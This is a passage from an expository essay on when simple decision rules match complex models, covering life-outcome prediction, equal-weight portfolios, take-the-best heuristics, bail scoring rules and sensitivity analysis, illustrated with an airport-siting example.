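| Basic demographic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| One question about whether and when the person intends to have a child | 0.64 | not available |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling set by chance in conception and pregnancy | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The best models seem to triple the demographic model's score, but part of that gain probably comes from the scoring, which makes it weaker evidence for complexity than its size suggests. The demographic model predicted a birth only when the estimated probability was above 50%, and few people reach that level when only 15% to 22% have a child. The competing teams could choose a lower threshold, and several tuned it to raise their scores.

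Only 38% of the survey models predicted better than the intentions question. Two of the models did much worse when the researchers removed it, and nothing else in the survey could replace it. The registers covered millions more people and held decades of records, but they didn't include people's intentions. The best register model predicted no better than the best survey model, even when the researchers tested both on the same people. Dawes's point about knowing what to look at applies especially strongly here, because one well-chosen question was more useful than a standard list of demographic facts.

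Newer kinds of model have not changed this picture much. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LifeSentence* that conventional methods may do poorly because they discard the order of events in a life, and they trained a 24-billion-parameter language model to use that order. In the Dutch challenge, a fine-tuned language model and a transformer trained on sequences of life events both scored 0.57 on the registers, just below the 0.59 of an ordinary ensemble of decision trees. Those entries date from 2024, and stronger language models now exist.

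### Equal-weight portfolios

Investors face a similar problem when they divide money among assets. In standard portfolio theory, the optimal mix has the best balance of expected return and risk. To find it for 50 funds, an investor must estimate 1,325 numbers (50 expected returns, 50 variances and 1,225 covariances), but ten years of monthly data contain only 120 returns for each fund. The crude alternative, known as 1/N, is to put an equal share in each fund.

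DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 more sophisticated models on seven datasets. None consistently beat 1/N on the Sharpe ratio (average return above a safe investment, divided by its variability) or on two other measures, because errors in the estimates more than cancelled the gain from optimizing. An earlier version, Uppal, Garlappi and DeMiguel's *How Inefficient is the 1/N Asset-Allocation Strategy?*, reported the stronger finding that 1/N typically did better than the optimal policies. Popular accounts sometimes make the result sound stronger still. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, quotes the claim that an investor with fifty funds would need about 500 years of data before optimization outperformed 1/N, and warns that the academic evidence behind it is less straightforward.

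Economists still disagree about how general the result is. Kritzman and colleagues have defended optimization, arguing that the outcome depends on the length of the sample and the quality of the estimates. *Correlation Structures and Regime Shifts in Nordic Stock Markets* (2026) points to many studies in which minimum-variance portfolios often beat equal weights after adjusting for risk. These portfolios aim only for the lowest risk, so they need no estimates of expected returns, which are a major source of error. But *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* (2026) again found that its alternatives did not significantly outperform equal weights. Li warns that a rule may look good only because of the dataset its supporters chose, and proposes using many datasets at once to test 13 rules that supposedly beat equal weights.

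Even where 1/N wins, it wins because investors can't estimate 1,325 numbers well enough. The best portfolio may still have 50 very different weights. A planner with much better estimates could find that portfolio and make more money, but a reviewer would have no simple explanation of why its weights were right.

### When a tie shows only noise

A dean once dismissed Dawes's admissions formula because its correlation with later ratings was only 0.4, against 0.2 for the committee, and "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that explaining 16% of the variance is better than explaining 4%. But weak prediction is a problem when using these studies as evidence of simplicity, because one model can hardly beat another when the cues predict very little.

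Let ρ be the correlation between the outcome and the best forecast that anyone could make from the cues, and let c be the correlation between that forecast and a crude one. The errors of the best forecast are unrelated to anything calculated from the cues, so

correlation of the crude forecast with the outcome = ρc

and the crude forecast explains a share ρ²c² of the variance. Take a crude forecast with c² = 0.5, which misses half of everything predictable. If the cues can explain 80% of the variance, it explains 40%, and nobody would call that a tie. If they can explain 4%, it explains 2%, and a study of a few hundred people would probably not detect the difference. What matters is therefore the share of the predictable variation that the crude forecast captures, and an outcome with an R² of 0.03 can tell us almost nothing about it.

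The ellipse task is the only highly predictable one in Dawes's table, and it shows how much accuracy bad weights lose when noise is low. The formula treated size, shape and greyness alike, so equal weights were correct by construction. If the three dimensions were uncorrelated, randomly weighted scores would have an average correlation of about 0.87 with equally weighted ones. Multiplying this by 0.97, the correlation achieved with equal weights, gives 0.84, the table's figure for random weights. The variance explained falls from about 94% with equal weights to 71% with random weights.

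Evidence from real lives is more favourable to simple models. Among the most predictable tenth of the outcomes that Cantrell and colleagues studied, the best models had a median R² of 0.35 and a median gain of 0.06 over a single cue, so one cue typically captured around four fifths of what the best model could predict. For height at fifteen, two cues matched the best model. The child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33, and adding the child's height percentile at nine raised it to 0.62.

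These cues work partly because each combines the effects of many causes. A child's height at nine already reflects genes, diet and illness, and Sivak and colleagues suggest that an intention to have a child summarizes other influences that neither dataset records. A forecast can therefore need only one or two cues even if the outcome has hundreds of causes, so being able to predict a result from a few facts is little evidence that a few reasons explain it.

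Much of the remaining error may come from facts that nobody recorded. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in the American survey. The best model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for one boy, but he reported 1.75. His grades had fallen because he was attending online school from the basement that term and playing video games, and they recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. The interviewers did not find a small set of additional survey questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts.

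Yan and Rahal (2024) stress in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to some body of information. A forecaster who knew about the basement, and about thousands of similar details in other homes, might predict much better and need a much longer list of cues. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) show in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* that noise can also hide complicated relationships more than simple ones. A tie on today's data therefore can't establish how many facts a better-informed planner would use.

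### From forecasting every case to choosing one option

Critics objected in the 1970s that a correlation over all cases is the wrong way to judge a decision. Dawes replied that most social choices are comparative. A graduate school has a fixed number of places and wants the best applicants, so it needs a good ranking, and a correlation is a good measure of how good a ranking is.

He was largely right for an ordinary pool of applicants. If scores and outcomes are normally distributed, a school that takes the top scorer out of ten can expect that student's outcome to be above average by about 1.54 standard deviations times the score's validity (its correlation with the outcome). The expected gain is 0.74 standard deviations when the validity is 0.48, and 0.29 when it is 0.19. A crude score that correlates 0.9 with the best one keeps 90% of the gain.

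But by the time a reviewer sees the options, someone has usually removed the dominated ones. Those that remain trade one merit against another, so McClelland's objection applies. They are also likely to be unusual, since the point of a search is to find something much better than average. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the cases that every team predicted worst tended to be furthest from the average, such as children with exceptionally high or low grades. This is partly inevitable, because a forecaster with weak cues has to keep most predictions near the average. Even so, a model can be nearly right about most children and still predict poorly which of them will come top.

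## Tests of decision rules that use one or a few cues

The equal-weight models in Dawes's studies used every cue, but a reviewer with a one-page summary also needs to know how much accuracy a forecaster loses by leaving most cues out. Psychologists have tested this with rules that compare two options on one cue at a time and stop at the first cue that distinguishes them. These rules are often within a few percentage points of the accuracy of methods that use every cue, but researchers disagree about why, and some of the proposed reasons would not apply to a choice like the ministry's.

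### Take-the-best and tallying

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, proposed a rule called take-the-best for judging which of two things has more of something unobserved, such as which of two cities has more people. The forecaster first ranks the cues by validity, which here means how often a cue is right among the pairs it can tell apart. If a cue gives R right answers and W wrong ones, its validity is R/(R + W). The forecaster then works through three steps:

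1. Compare the two options on the most valid cue.
2. If they differ, choose the one the cue favours and ignore all the other cues.
3. If they are the same, move to the next cue, and guess if none is left.

Tallying is equal weighting for yes-or-no cues. The forecaster counts the cues in favour of each option and chooses the one with more.

In *One-Reason Decision Making*, Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008) apply both rules to homelessness in American cities. In this extract from their data, 1 means that a cue points to more homelessness and 0 means less. Rent control is the most valid cue, at 0.90, and the others are listed in descending order of validity.

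| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Above-average temperature | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tally | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

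Neither Chicago nor New Orleans has rent control, so take-the-best moves on to vacant homes, where the cities differ, and picks Chicago. Tallying also picks Chicago, by four to three, and both rules are right. New York has rent control and Chicago doesn't, so take-the-best picks New York on the first cue. Tallying also picks New York, by five to four, but both rules are wrong because Chicago has more homeless people. Each rule gets five of the six pairs right. Take-the-best uses two cues per pair on average, while tallying always uses six.

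### The contest on twenty datasets

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the two rules with multiple regression on 20 datasets, ten of them from a textbook on regression. The tasks included predicting house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall and high-school dropout rates. The researchers fitted each method to half of the objects in a dataset and tested it on pairs from the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, give the average results, including those for Minimalist, a rule that works like take-the-best but tries the cues in random order.

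| Method | Cues used per decision | Correct on the fitted half | Correct on the new half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

According to *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009), experienced decision theorists had guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 points worse than regression. One of them, Ward Edwards, was so surprised by the result that he wrote a limerick about it.

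A lead of three points is small, and the conditions put regression at a disadvantage. The datasets had between 11 and 395 objects, so in the smallest one the regression had to estimate its weights from five or six objects. The result for Minimalist may matter more to a reviewer. Trying the cues in random order lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, when guessing would give 50%. A forecaster can ignore most cues and lose little accuracy, but only after finding out which ones to try first.

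### When a few cues give the same answer as all of them

A weighted sum prefers option A to option B when

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ > 0

where w₁ is the weight of the first cue, d₁ is A's score on it minus B's, and the cues run from the largest weight to the smallest. Someone can often work out the sign of this sum without knowing the weights. There are three conditions that make this possible.

The first is simple dominance, the test the ministry used to drop Vale. The dominant option scores highest under any positive weights, and any single cue on which the options differ is enough to identify it.

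Cumulative dominance requires less of the options but more of the forecaster, who has to know the order of the weights. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, explains it with two piles of American coins. One has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1. The first pile does not dominate the second, because it has fewer fifty-cent coins. But its running totals, starting from the most valuable coin, are 6, 10 and 12, against 3, 8 and 9. It is ahead at every stage, so it must be worth more. To see why, rewrite the sum for three cues as

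(w₁ − w₂)d₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(d₁ + d₂) + w₃(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

When the weights are in descending order, every bracket of weights is positive or zero, so the total is positive whenever the running totals of the differences are all positive. For the coins, the total is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 3, or $2.60, the difference between $8.20 and $5.60. A person who knew only that dollars are worth more than half-dollars, and half-dollars more than dimes, would choose correctly.

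The third condition is that the weights are noncompensatory, meaning that each is larger than all the later ones combined, as with 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the cues are also yes-or-no, the first cue on which two options differ always decides which has the larger weighted sum, because the remaining cues together cannot outweigh it. This can fail with finer scores. For example, a deficit of 0.9 on a cue with weight 0.5 outweighs a lead of 0.1 on a cue with weight 1.

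Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth (2006), in *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice*, show that cumulative dominance explains much more of the success of one-cue-at-a-time rules than simple dominance does. If ten yes-or-no cues are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no, simple dominance holds in about 11% of pairs of options and cumulative dominance in about 67%, counting pairs that tie on every cue. With twenty cues, the figures are about 1% and 49%.

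Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Garcia (2014), in *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice*, found that with continuous attributes, only a minority of choice problems frequently contain an option that cumulatively dominates the rest. Suppose the minister choosing between the airport sites knows only that noise matters most, then cost, then journey time. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, Ridge's running lead over Heath is 0.73 after noise and 0.39 after cost, but −0.03 after journey time. Ridge therefore narrowly fails to dominate Heath cumulatively, and the order of the weights alone does not settle the choice.

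### Şimşek's test on 51 datasets

In 2013 Şimşek measured how often the three conditions hold in 51 real datasets from fields such as medicine, ecology, sport and business. Each dataset had 12 to 601 objects and 3 to 21 attributes. For each pair of objects, Şimşek fitted a linear rule to data that excluded both, using a form of regression that shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. Şimşek then checked whether a simpler rule would choose the same object as the linear rule, and how often each was right. Şimşek did this with the original data and again after splitting each numeric attribute at its median into high and low.

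| Share of pairs in the median dataset | Numeric data | Yes-or-no data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One object simply dominates, or the two tie | 16% | 54% |
| One object cumulatively dominates, or the two tie | 62% | 89% |
| The first cue that differs gives the linear rule's answer | 85% | 96% |

The median accuracy of the one-cue-at-a-time rule was 96% of the linear rule's with numeric data and 100% with yes-or-no data. These percentages slightly overstate the one-cue rule's performance, because guessing is right half the time. With numeric data, the linear rule was right on an average of 79% of pairs. A rule with 96% of that accuracy is right on 76% and keeps about nine tenths of the improvement over guessing. The 100% is also relative to a lower standard, since splitting the attributes into high and low reduced the linear rule's average accuracy to 74%. The one-cue rule also failed badly on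 some datasets. In the worst numeric dataset it had 51% of the linear rule's accuracy, so it did no better than guessing.

Strictly noncompensatory weights were rare, appearing in fewer than 1% of the fitted linear rules in 32 of the 51 datasets. The first cue still usually determined the decision, because later cues can overturn it only if enough of them point the other way. Suppose three independent yes-or-no cues have weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. These weights are compensatory because the first is smaller than the other two combined. But both of the other cues have to oppose the first to overturn it. If each cue is equally likely to be yes or no, that happens in one out of sixteen cases where the two options differ on the first cue. Positive correlation between the cues makes it rarer still.

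Şimşek took the order and direction of the cues from the linear rule, so the study shows that a one-cue rule can imitate a linear one, but not that anyone could have learned the right order without the linear rule. Şimşek and Buckmann later tested this in *Learning From Small Samples*, where each method learned from half of the objects in 63 datasets. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum, was right on 74.7% of new pairs. Take-the-best was right on 74.3%, a single cue with no fallback except guessing on 73.4%, and tallying on 72.5%. Tallying was generally the best method when there were only a few examples to learn from.

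### Rules for bail and other decisions

Bail decisions are a less artificial test than comparing pairs of cities. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) examines 165,000 nonviolent cases in which American judges had to release a defendant before trial or set bail. The judges could legally set bail only because of the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. The researchers built a score from two facts, the defendant's age and the number of past failures to appear. Defendants under 21 get 8 points, and the points for age fall in steps to 0 at 51. One past failure adds 6, two add 8, three add 9, and four or more add 10.

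Under a rule that releases everyone who scores below 10.5, a 22-year-old with one past failure scores 12 and faces bail, while a 35-year-old with the same record scores 8 and is released. The judges had released 69% of defendants, and 13.3% of all defendants missed a court date. The rule would release 84%, with an estimated 13.6% missing one. A random forest, which averaged the predictions of a thousand decision trees, used 64 facts about each case and did almost exactly as well as the two-fact score.

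Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers had to estimate it. They checked how much a hidden factor, such as a judge's impression of the defendant, could distort their estimates. A factor that doubled the odds of release, and doubled or halved the odds of a missed court date, typically moved the estimates by half a percentage point. The judges were a weak benchmark, because some released over 90% of defendants and others only half. The same caution applies to an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues, cited in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), that machine learning could cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime, because it is also based on a comparison with judges. The model was complex, so the estimate doesn't show whether a simple rule would have done the same.

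Complex models did better on other data. Jung and colleagues selected a few features by stepwise regression, estimated their weights, and rounded the weights to small whole numbers. They tested this method on 22 public datasets with an average of 38 features, about as many as the engineers' forty facts about each airport site. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (such as a malignant tumour) gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Rules with at most five features averaged 87%, about the same as logistic regression on all the features, but a random forest averaged 92%. Since a weighted sum of all the features did no better than a sum of five, the forest's advantage probably came from curved relationships and interactions between features, which a weighted sum can't represent.

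Jung and colleagues also derived how much accuracy a simplified score should lose. If simplifying acts like random error added to the full score, then

AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the full model) / √(1 + γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and γ is the variance of the added error divided by the variance of the full scores within each class. The average γ for the five-feature rules was 0.22, with a full logistic regression as the standard. At that level an AUC of 0.90 falls only to 0.88. An AUC of 0.99 falls to 0.98, which sounds like less, but it nearly doubles the number of pairs in the wrong order. Simplification is proportionally more expensive where the full model is already very good.

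### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the success of simple rules by dividing a forecaster's error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that would remain if the forecaster averaged the predictions from many samples. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to another, and noise is whatever no method can predict. A flexible method has little bias, but in a small sample it fits chance variation as well as real patterns. For example, Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves to samples of 30 daily temperatures from London. Curves with more bends fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree 4) was best at predicting other days.

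Take-the-best keeps variance low by ignoring how the cues overlap. When researchers modified it to account for the overlap, its accuracy at predicting which German city is larger fell to about the level of more complex methods. Gigerenzer and his colleagues use the term "ecological rationality" for the fit between a rule and the structure of the information in a task, and they do not claim that simple rules are always best. Take-the-best suits tasks where the cue weights fall off steeply or there are few cues compared with objects, while tallying does better as more cues become available.

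Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reply that throwing information away is never the best policy if the forecaster can weight it properly. They begin with ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimize

squared error on the known cases + θ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

When θ is zero, the model is ordinary regression. A larger θ expresses a stronger prior belief that the weights are small, so it takes more data to move them. If the forecaster also knows the direction of each cue in advance, the weights shrink towards zero as θ grows without limit, but their ratios approach one. Only these ratios affect which option wins, so the model becomes tallying. A second model, which penalizes information about how cues overlap, becomes take-the-best in the same way.

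Each rule is therefore one end of a scale, with regression at the other. On all 20 datasets from the 1999 contest, some point between the two ends predicted best. Sample size also mattered, as Gigerenzer's account suggests it would. Take-the-best predicted house prices better than ordinary regression when each had 20 cases to learn from, but worse when each had 100.

The two sides mostly agree about the data. Simple rules predict better than a method that gives small samples too much weight and worse than one that gives them the right weight, but a forecaster has to work out that weight in advance. As with the equal-weight portfolios, a planner with far more data would have less reason to simplify.

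A third line of work starts from noise in the outcomes. Computer scientists call all the models that predict a dataset almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set. A large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model, and *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which it must. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues argue that noise leads to large Rashomon sets in stages. Noisy outcomes make a model's measured errors more variable, so complex models do worse on new cases than on the cases used to fit them. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower decision trees. The researchers showed on 19 datasets that a larger share of the models in the simpler class are nearly as good as the best one in that class. This makes it easier to find a model that is simpler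 still.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) concludes that very sparse models do about as well as complicated ones for most noisy problems with tabular data. In Rudin's own work on fires and explosions in New York manholes, no complex method improved on logistic regression. Rudin's idea of simplicity is broader than take-the-best, and includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, even one with curves in which risk falls with age and then levels off. Rudin expects the argument to be weaker for problems with little noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph, where very complex networks perform far better.

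### Comparisons with current models

Rudin also wrote that complex neural networks had not "made a dent" in noisy problems. Tabular foundation models are a newer test of that claim. They are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, and they can use the known cases in a new table to predict further rows without more training. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that its model outperforms carefully tuned tree-based models, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes such results as frequent on small and medium-sized datasets. *TabTune* (2025) puts the typical gain in accuracy at 2 to 4 percentage points.

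The gains are uneven. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the newer TabPFN-3 scores 0.842 on a diabetes dataset and XGBoost, a standard tree-based method, scores 0.828, a difference within the margin of error. On two sets of intensive-care records, TabPFN-3 scores lower than XGBoost (0.792 against 0.819, and 0.759 against 0.792). In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), the paper's own model scores higher than logistic regression on a breast cancer dataset (0.886 against 0.852) but lower on another (0.976 against 1.000).

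These results weaken the case for simple rules only slightly. The methods they compare all use every cue, so the figures do not directly measure how far a two-cue rule would now fall behind. The gap is probably somewhat wider than the five points of AUC that Jung and colleagues found with a random forest.

### From pairs of cities to a shortlist of plans

Most of these tests measure whether a few cues can match a weighted sum, which may not be a high standard. A weighted sum cannot express the argument from the Lords debate that a coastal airport would reduce noise only if Luton closed. The evidence on how much this limitation matters is mixed. Decision trees, which can represent such conditions, did no better than logistic regression in Şimşek and Buckmann's study, but the random forest in Jung and colleagues' study clearly did better.

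The tests also included dominated objects. In the median yes-or-no dataset, any cue would get about half of the pairs right. Without such pairs, the first cue would still agree with the linear rule on about 91% of yes-or-no pairs and 82% of numeric pairs, if Şimşek's medians all came from a single dataset. But a shortlist removes more than these pairs, because it leaves out every dominated option, so McClelland's objection applies here too.

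A one-cue rule can then pick the worst option, as it does in the airport example. With the earlier weights, a minister who considered only noise, the most important attribute, would choose Marsh, which has the lowest weighted score of the four sites.

As in Dawes's studies, people had also chosen the cues before any of the rules ran. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published Şimşek's first study, doubted whether the 51 datasets represented the decisions people typically make. Jung and colleagues chose problems that a person could plausibly learn to solve with the features provided. Their method did find five useful features among dozens without expert help, so a computer can do some of the choosing. But it needed many past cases with known outcomes, as take-the-best did to order its cues. A choice among four airport sites has no comparable set of past cases from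 which to learn whether noise or cost should come first.

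## Sensitivity analyses that ask which uncertain inputs drive a decision

Even without past cases to learn from, the ministry's analysts can build a model of the choice and use a sensitivity analysis to test whether only a few uncertain inputs determine which site is best. In many models, a few inputs account for most of the uncertainty in a forecast. But their number depends on how the analyst measures importance, and an input can change the forecast a great deal without changing the choice.

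### Changing one input at a time

Suppose the analysts convert cost, noise and journey time into money and estimate how much better Ridge is than Heath. The estimate depends on six uncertain inputs. Across their plausible ranges, growth in air travel could change Ridge's advantage by £1 billion, soil conditions by £500 million, house prices by £200 million, and three minor inputs by £100 million each. The effects add up, so the effect of one input doesn't depend on the values of the others.

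Analysts usually present such figures in a tornado diagram. They set every input to its best estimate, then move one input to the low end and then the high end of its range, recording the result each time. They return that input to its best estimate before moving the next. Each input gets a horizontal bar spanning its two results, with the longest bar at the top, so the chart narrows towards the bottom like a tornado.

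If Ridge's estimated advantage is £200 million, the bar for air travel runs from −£300 million to £700 million, and the bar for soil from −£50 million to £450 million. Both bars cross zero, below which Heath is the better site, while the other four stay above it. A minister could see from this chart in a minute that two inputs account for 75% of the total swing and that no other input could reverse the choice by itself.

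### Dividing up the variance

The second method varies all the inputs together. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution, draws thousands of random combinations, runs the model on each, and calculates how much of the variance in the results comes from each input. The basic measure is the first-order index:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the model's result, and E[Y | X] is its average when X is known and the other inputs still vary. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, explain the index as the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if X were fixed.

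When independent inputs add up and their distributions have the same shape, each input's share of the variance is proportional to the square of its swing. The squares here are 100, 25, 4, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 132. Air travel and soil account for 125 of that, or 95% of the variance, compared with 75% of the swing. An analyst could truthfully report either figure. Learning the exact values of both inputs would reduce the standard deviation of the estimate by only 77%, less than the 95% suggests, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

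Two measures can disagree about which input matters most. *Value of Information, Scoring Rules and Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* (Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which an analyst forecasts the time until a critical event from two uncertain rates. Measured by variance, the second rate is 19% more important than the first. Under a measure that suits an analyst who has to report a whole probability distribution, it is about 11% less important. The variance index is the right one for an analyst who has to report an average and is penalized by the square of the error, which is a different task from choosing an airport site.

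The 95% also depends on the inputs being independent. Suppose the estimate also depended on a hundred small inputs with a swing of 1 each. Air travel and soil would account for only 13% of the total swing but still 56% of the variance, because independent errors tend to cancel out. But the hundred errors could all go the same way, for instance if the builders were optimistic about every item in the budget. They would then behave like one input with a swing of 100, and air travel and soil would account for about 1% of the variance. A list of the two most important inputs would omit the builders' optimism, the main source of error.

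### Whether knowing an input would change the choice

Neither method directly measures how much a decision-maker would gain by learning more. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Switzerland's choice among three underground sites for nuclear waste. One criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. A geological input might change that probability substantially without changing which site is best. Further research should go to an input that might have a smaller effect on the probability but be more likely to change the choice of site.

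The value of information on an input X captures this. It compares the decision-maker's prospects with and without knowing X in advance:

value of information on X = E[value of the best option once X is known] − value of the best option now

The result is in the same units as the decision's outcomes, such as pounds or weeks of life. It is also the most that any study of X could be worth on average, since real studies leave some doubt about X.

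Suppose every value in an input's range is equally likely and Ridge leads by £200 million. If the ministry could learn how fast air travel will grow, it would switch to Heath in 30% of cases, and in those cases Heath would be better by £150 million on average. The value of this information is therefore 0.3 × £150 million, or £45 million. For soil, the chance of a switch is 10% and the average gain is £25 million, so the value is £2.5 million. Learning any one of the other inputs would not change the choice, so it is worth nothing.

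| Input | Share of total swing | Share of variance | Value if the sites tie | Value if Ridge leads by £200 million | Value if Ridge leads by £400 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in air travel | 50% | 76% | £125 million | £45 million | £5 million |
| Soil conditions | 25% | 19% | £62.5 million | £2.5 million | 0 |
| House prices | 10% | 3% | £25 million | 0 | 0 |
| Each of the three minor inputs | 5% | 1% | £12.5 million | 0 | 0 |

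The number of inputs that matter therefore depends on how close the options are. All six matter if the sites tie, two matter if Ridge is slightly ahead, and one matters if it is further ahead. If Ridge leads by £600 million, no single input can reverse the choice, but air travel and soil together can. Learning the true values of both would be worth about £1.1 million, but an analyst who tested each input separately would not find that either matters.

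Felli and Hazen (1998), in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information*, argue that the common measures can dramatically overstate how sensitive a decision is. Those measures track how likely the choice is to change, but the change in payoff is often small. With the tied sites, for example, learning any of the six inputs would have a 50% chance of favouring Heath, so a measure based on that chance would rank all six equally. Yet learning about air travel is worth ten times as much as learning about a minor input.

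Felli and Hazen compared the measures on three published medical problems in that paper and on another in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (1999). The later paper uses a 1987 analysis of treatments for a cancer of the lower throat. Surgery followed by radiation was best, with an expected survival of 108 weeks after adjusting for quality of life. The original analysts thought the choice was very sensitive to one input, the improvement in disease-free survival from adding radiation to surgery, and somewhat sensitive to four others. Felli and Hazen found that learning the value of any one of these five inputs would add less than 1.2%, or about nine days, to the expected survival. The most valuable single input to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original analysts had not listed as sensitive.

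Learning all ten uncertain inputs in Felli and Hazen's version would have added about six weeks, or 5.6%. Learning the best pair would have added 3.3%, so two inputs provided nearly 60% of the value of knowing all ten. This supports the claim about inputs, though less strongly than the 95% in the airport example. Felli and Hazen had to choose the probability distributions themselves, using the ranges and comments in the original paper. They leave the decision-maker to judge whether a gain of a few weeks is significant. They report that their wider comparisons showed the same pattern of many false alarms and few missed inputs.

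A later paper, *Javelin Diagrams*, proposes adding the chance of a changed decision and the value of information to the bars of a tornado diagram, so that a reviewer could see at a glance whether a long bar matters for the choice.

The inputs that matter may also concern an option the planner rejected. In an invented example from Straub and colleagues, a planner chooses among three protection systems that cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. With expected damage included, the totals are €18.3 million, €15.8 million and €17.1 million, so the second system is best. The strength of the first system is uncertain, but it has no effect on the damage if the second is built. A sensitivity analysis of the recommended plan alone would therefore leave out this uncertainty, even though the first system would be the better choice if it proved strong enough. A reviewer also needs to know what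 could make the rejected plans better.

### How many inputs matter in earth-system models

Models of rivers, crops, soils and the atmosphere have many more inputs than the airport example. Wagener and Pianosi (2019), in *What has Global Sensitivity Analysis ever done for us?*, review about fifteen years of studies that varied the inputs of such models together. They conclude that the variability of any one output usually depends mainly on five or six parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in a model's equations. In one crop model with 47 parameters, fewer than ten had a dominant influence on the final yield. The remaining parameters may still have small effects or act in combination with others. The figure of five or six comes from examples in the literature, not from an average over a sample of models, so it is best treated as a rule of thumb.

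Studies that looked at several outputs of a model consistently found that each output depended on a small number of parameters, but that these differed from one output to another. An airport model might need five inputs for cost, five for noise and five for journey time. Each forecast would be simple by itself, but the minister would have to consider up to fifteen inputs to compare the sites.

Which inputs are influential also depends on the place. One study applied the same model of rainfall and river flow to 12 river basins and found that some parameters became steadily more or less influential from the drier basins to the wetter ones. Another study tested a land surface model at several sites in the southern United States. Differences in rainfall mattered most there, although the soil and vegetation parameters were expected to vary with soil type and land use.

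The main uncertainty can also depend on the planning horizon. In a study of coastal flood defences, local conditions such as the shape of the seabed near the shore were the largest source of uncertainty for roughly the next fifty years, and the choice of global climate scenario mattered only for longer-term planning. A summary of the main uncertainty could therefore be right for a sea wall built to last thirty years but wrong for one built to last a century. Wagener and Pianosi advise modellers not to assume that results from one site apply to another.

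Sometimes the most influential input is one that few people would have guessed. In a flood model that used radar to estimate rainfall, converting radar signals to rainfall created more uncertainty than the flood model's own parameters. In a model of the Venice lagoon, the initial amount of algae affected how long the water would lack oxygen much more than the inflow of nitrogen did. Short-term cuts in nitrogen might therefore achieve little unless longer-term measures also reduced the algae. Both findings are easy to explain to a reviewer, but reaching them required a systematic analysis.

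### Combinations of many parameters

The inputs in these examples have names, so a reviewer can ask an expert about them, but models of living cells often depend on a few unnamed quantities. Researchers call these models "sloppy" because most of their parameters can change enormously with little effect on the models' behaviour, as long as other parameters change to compensate.

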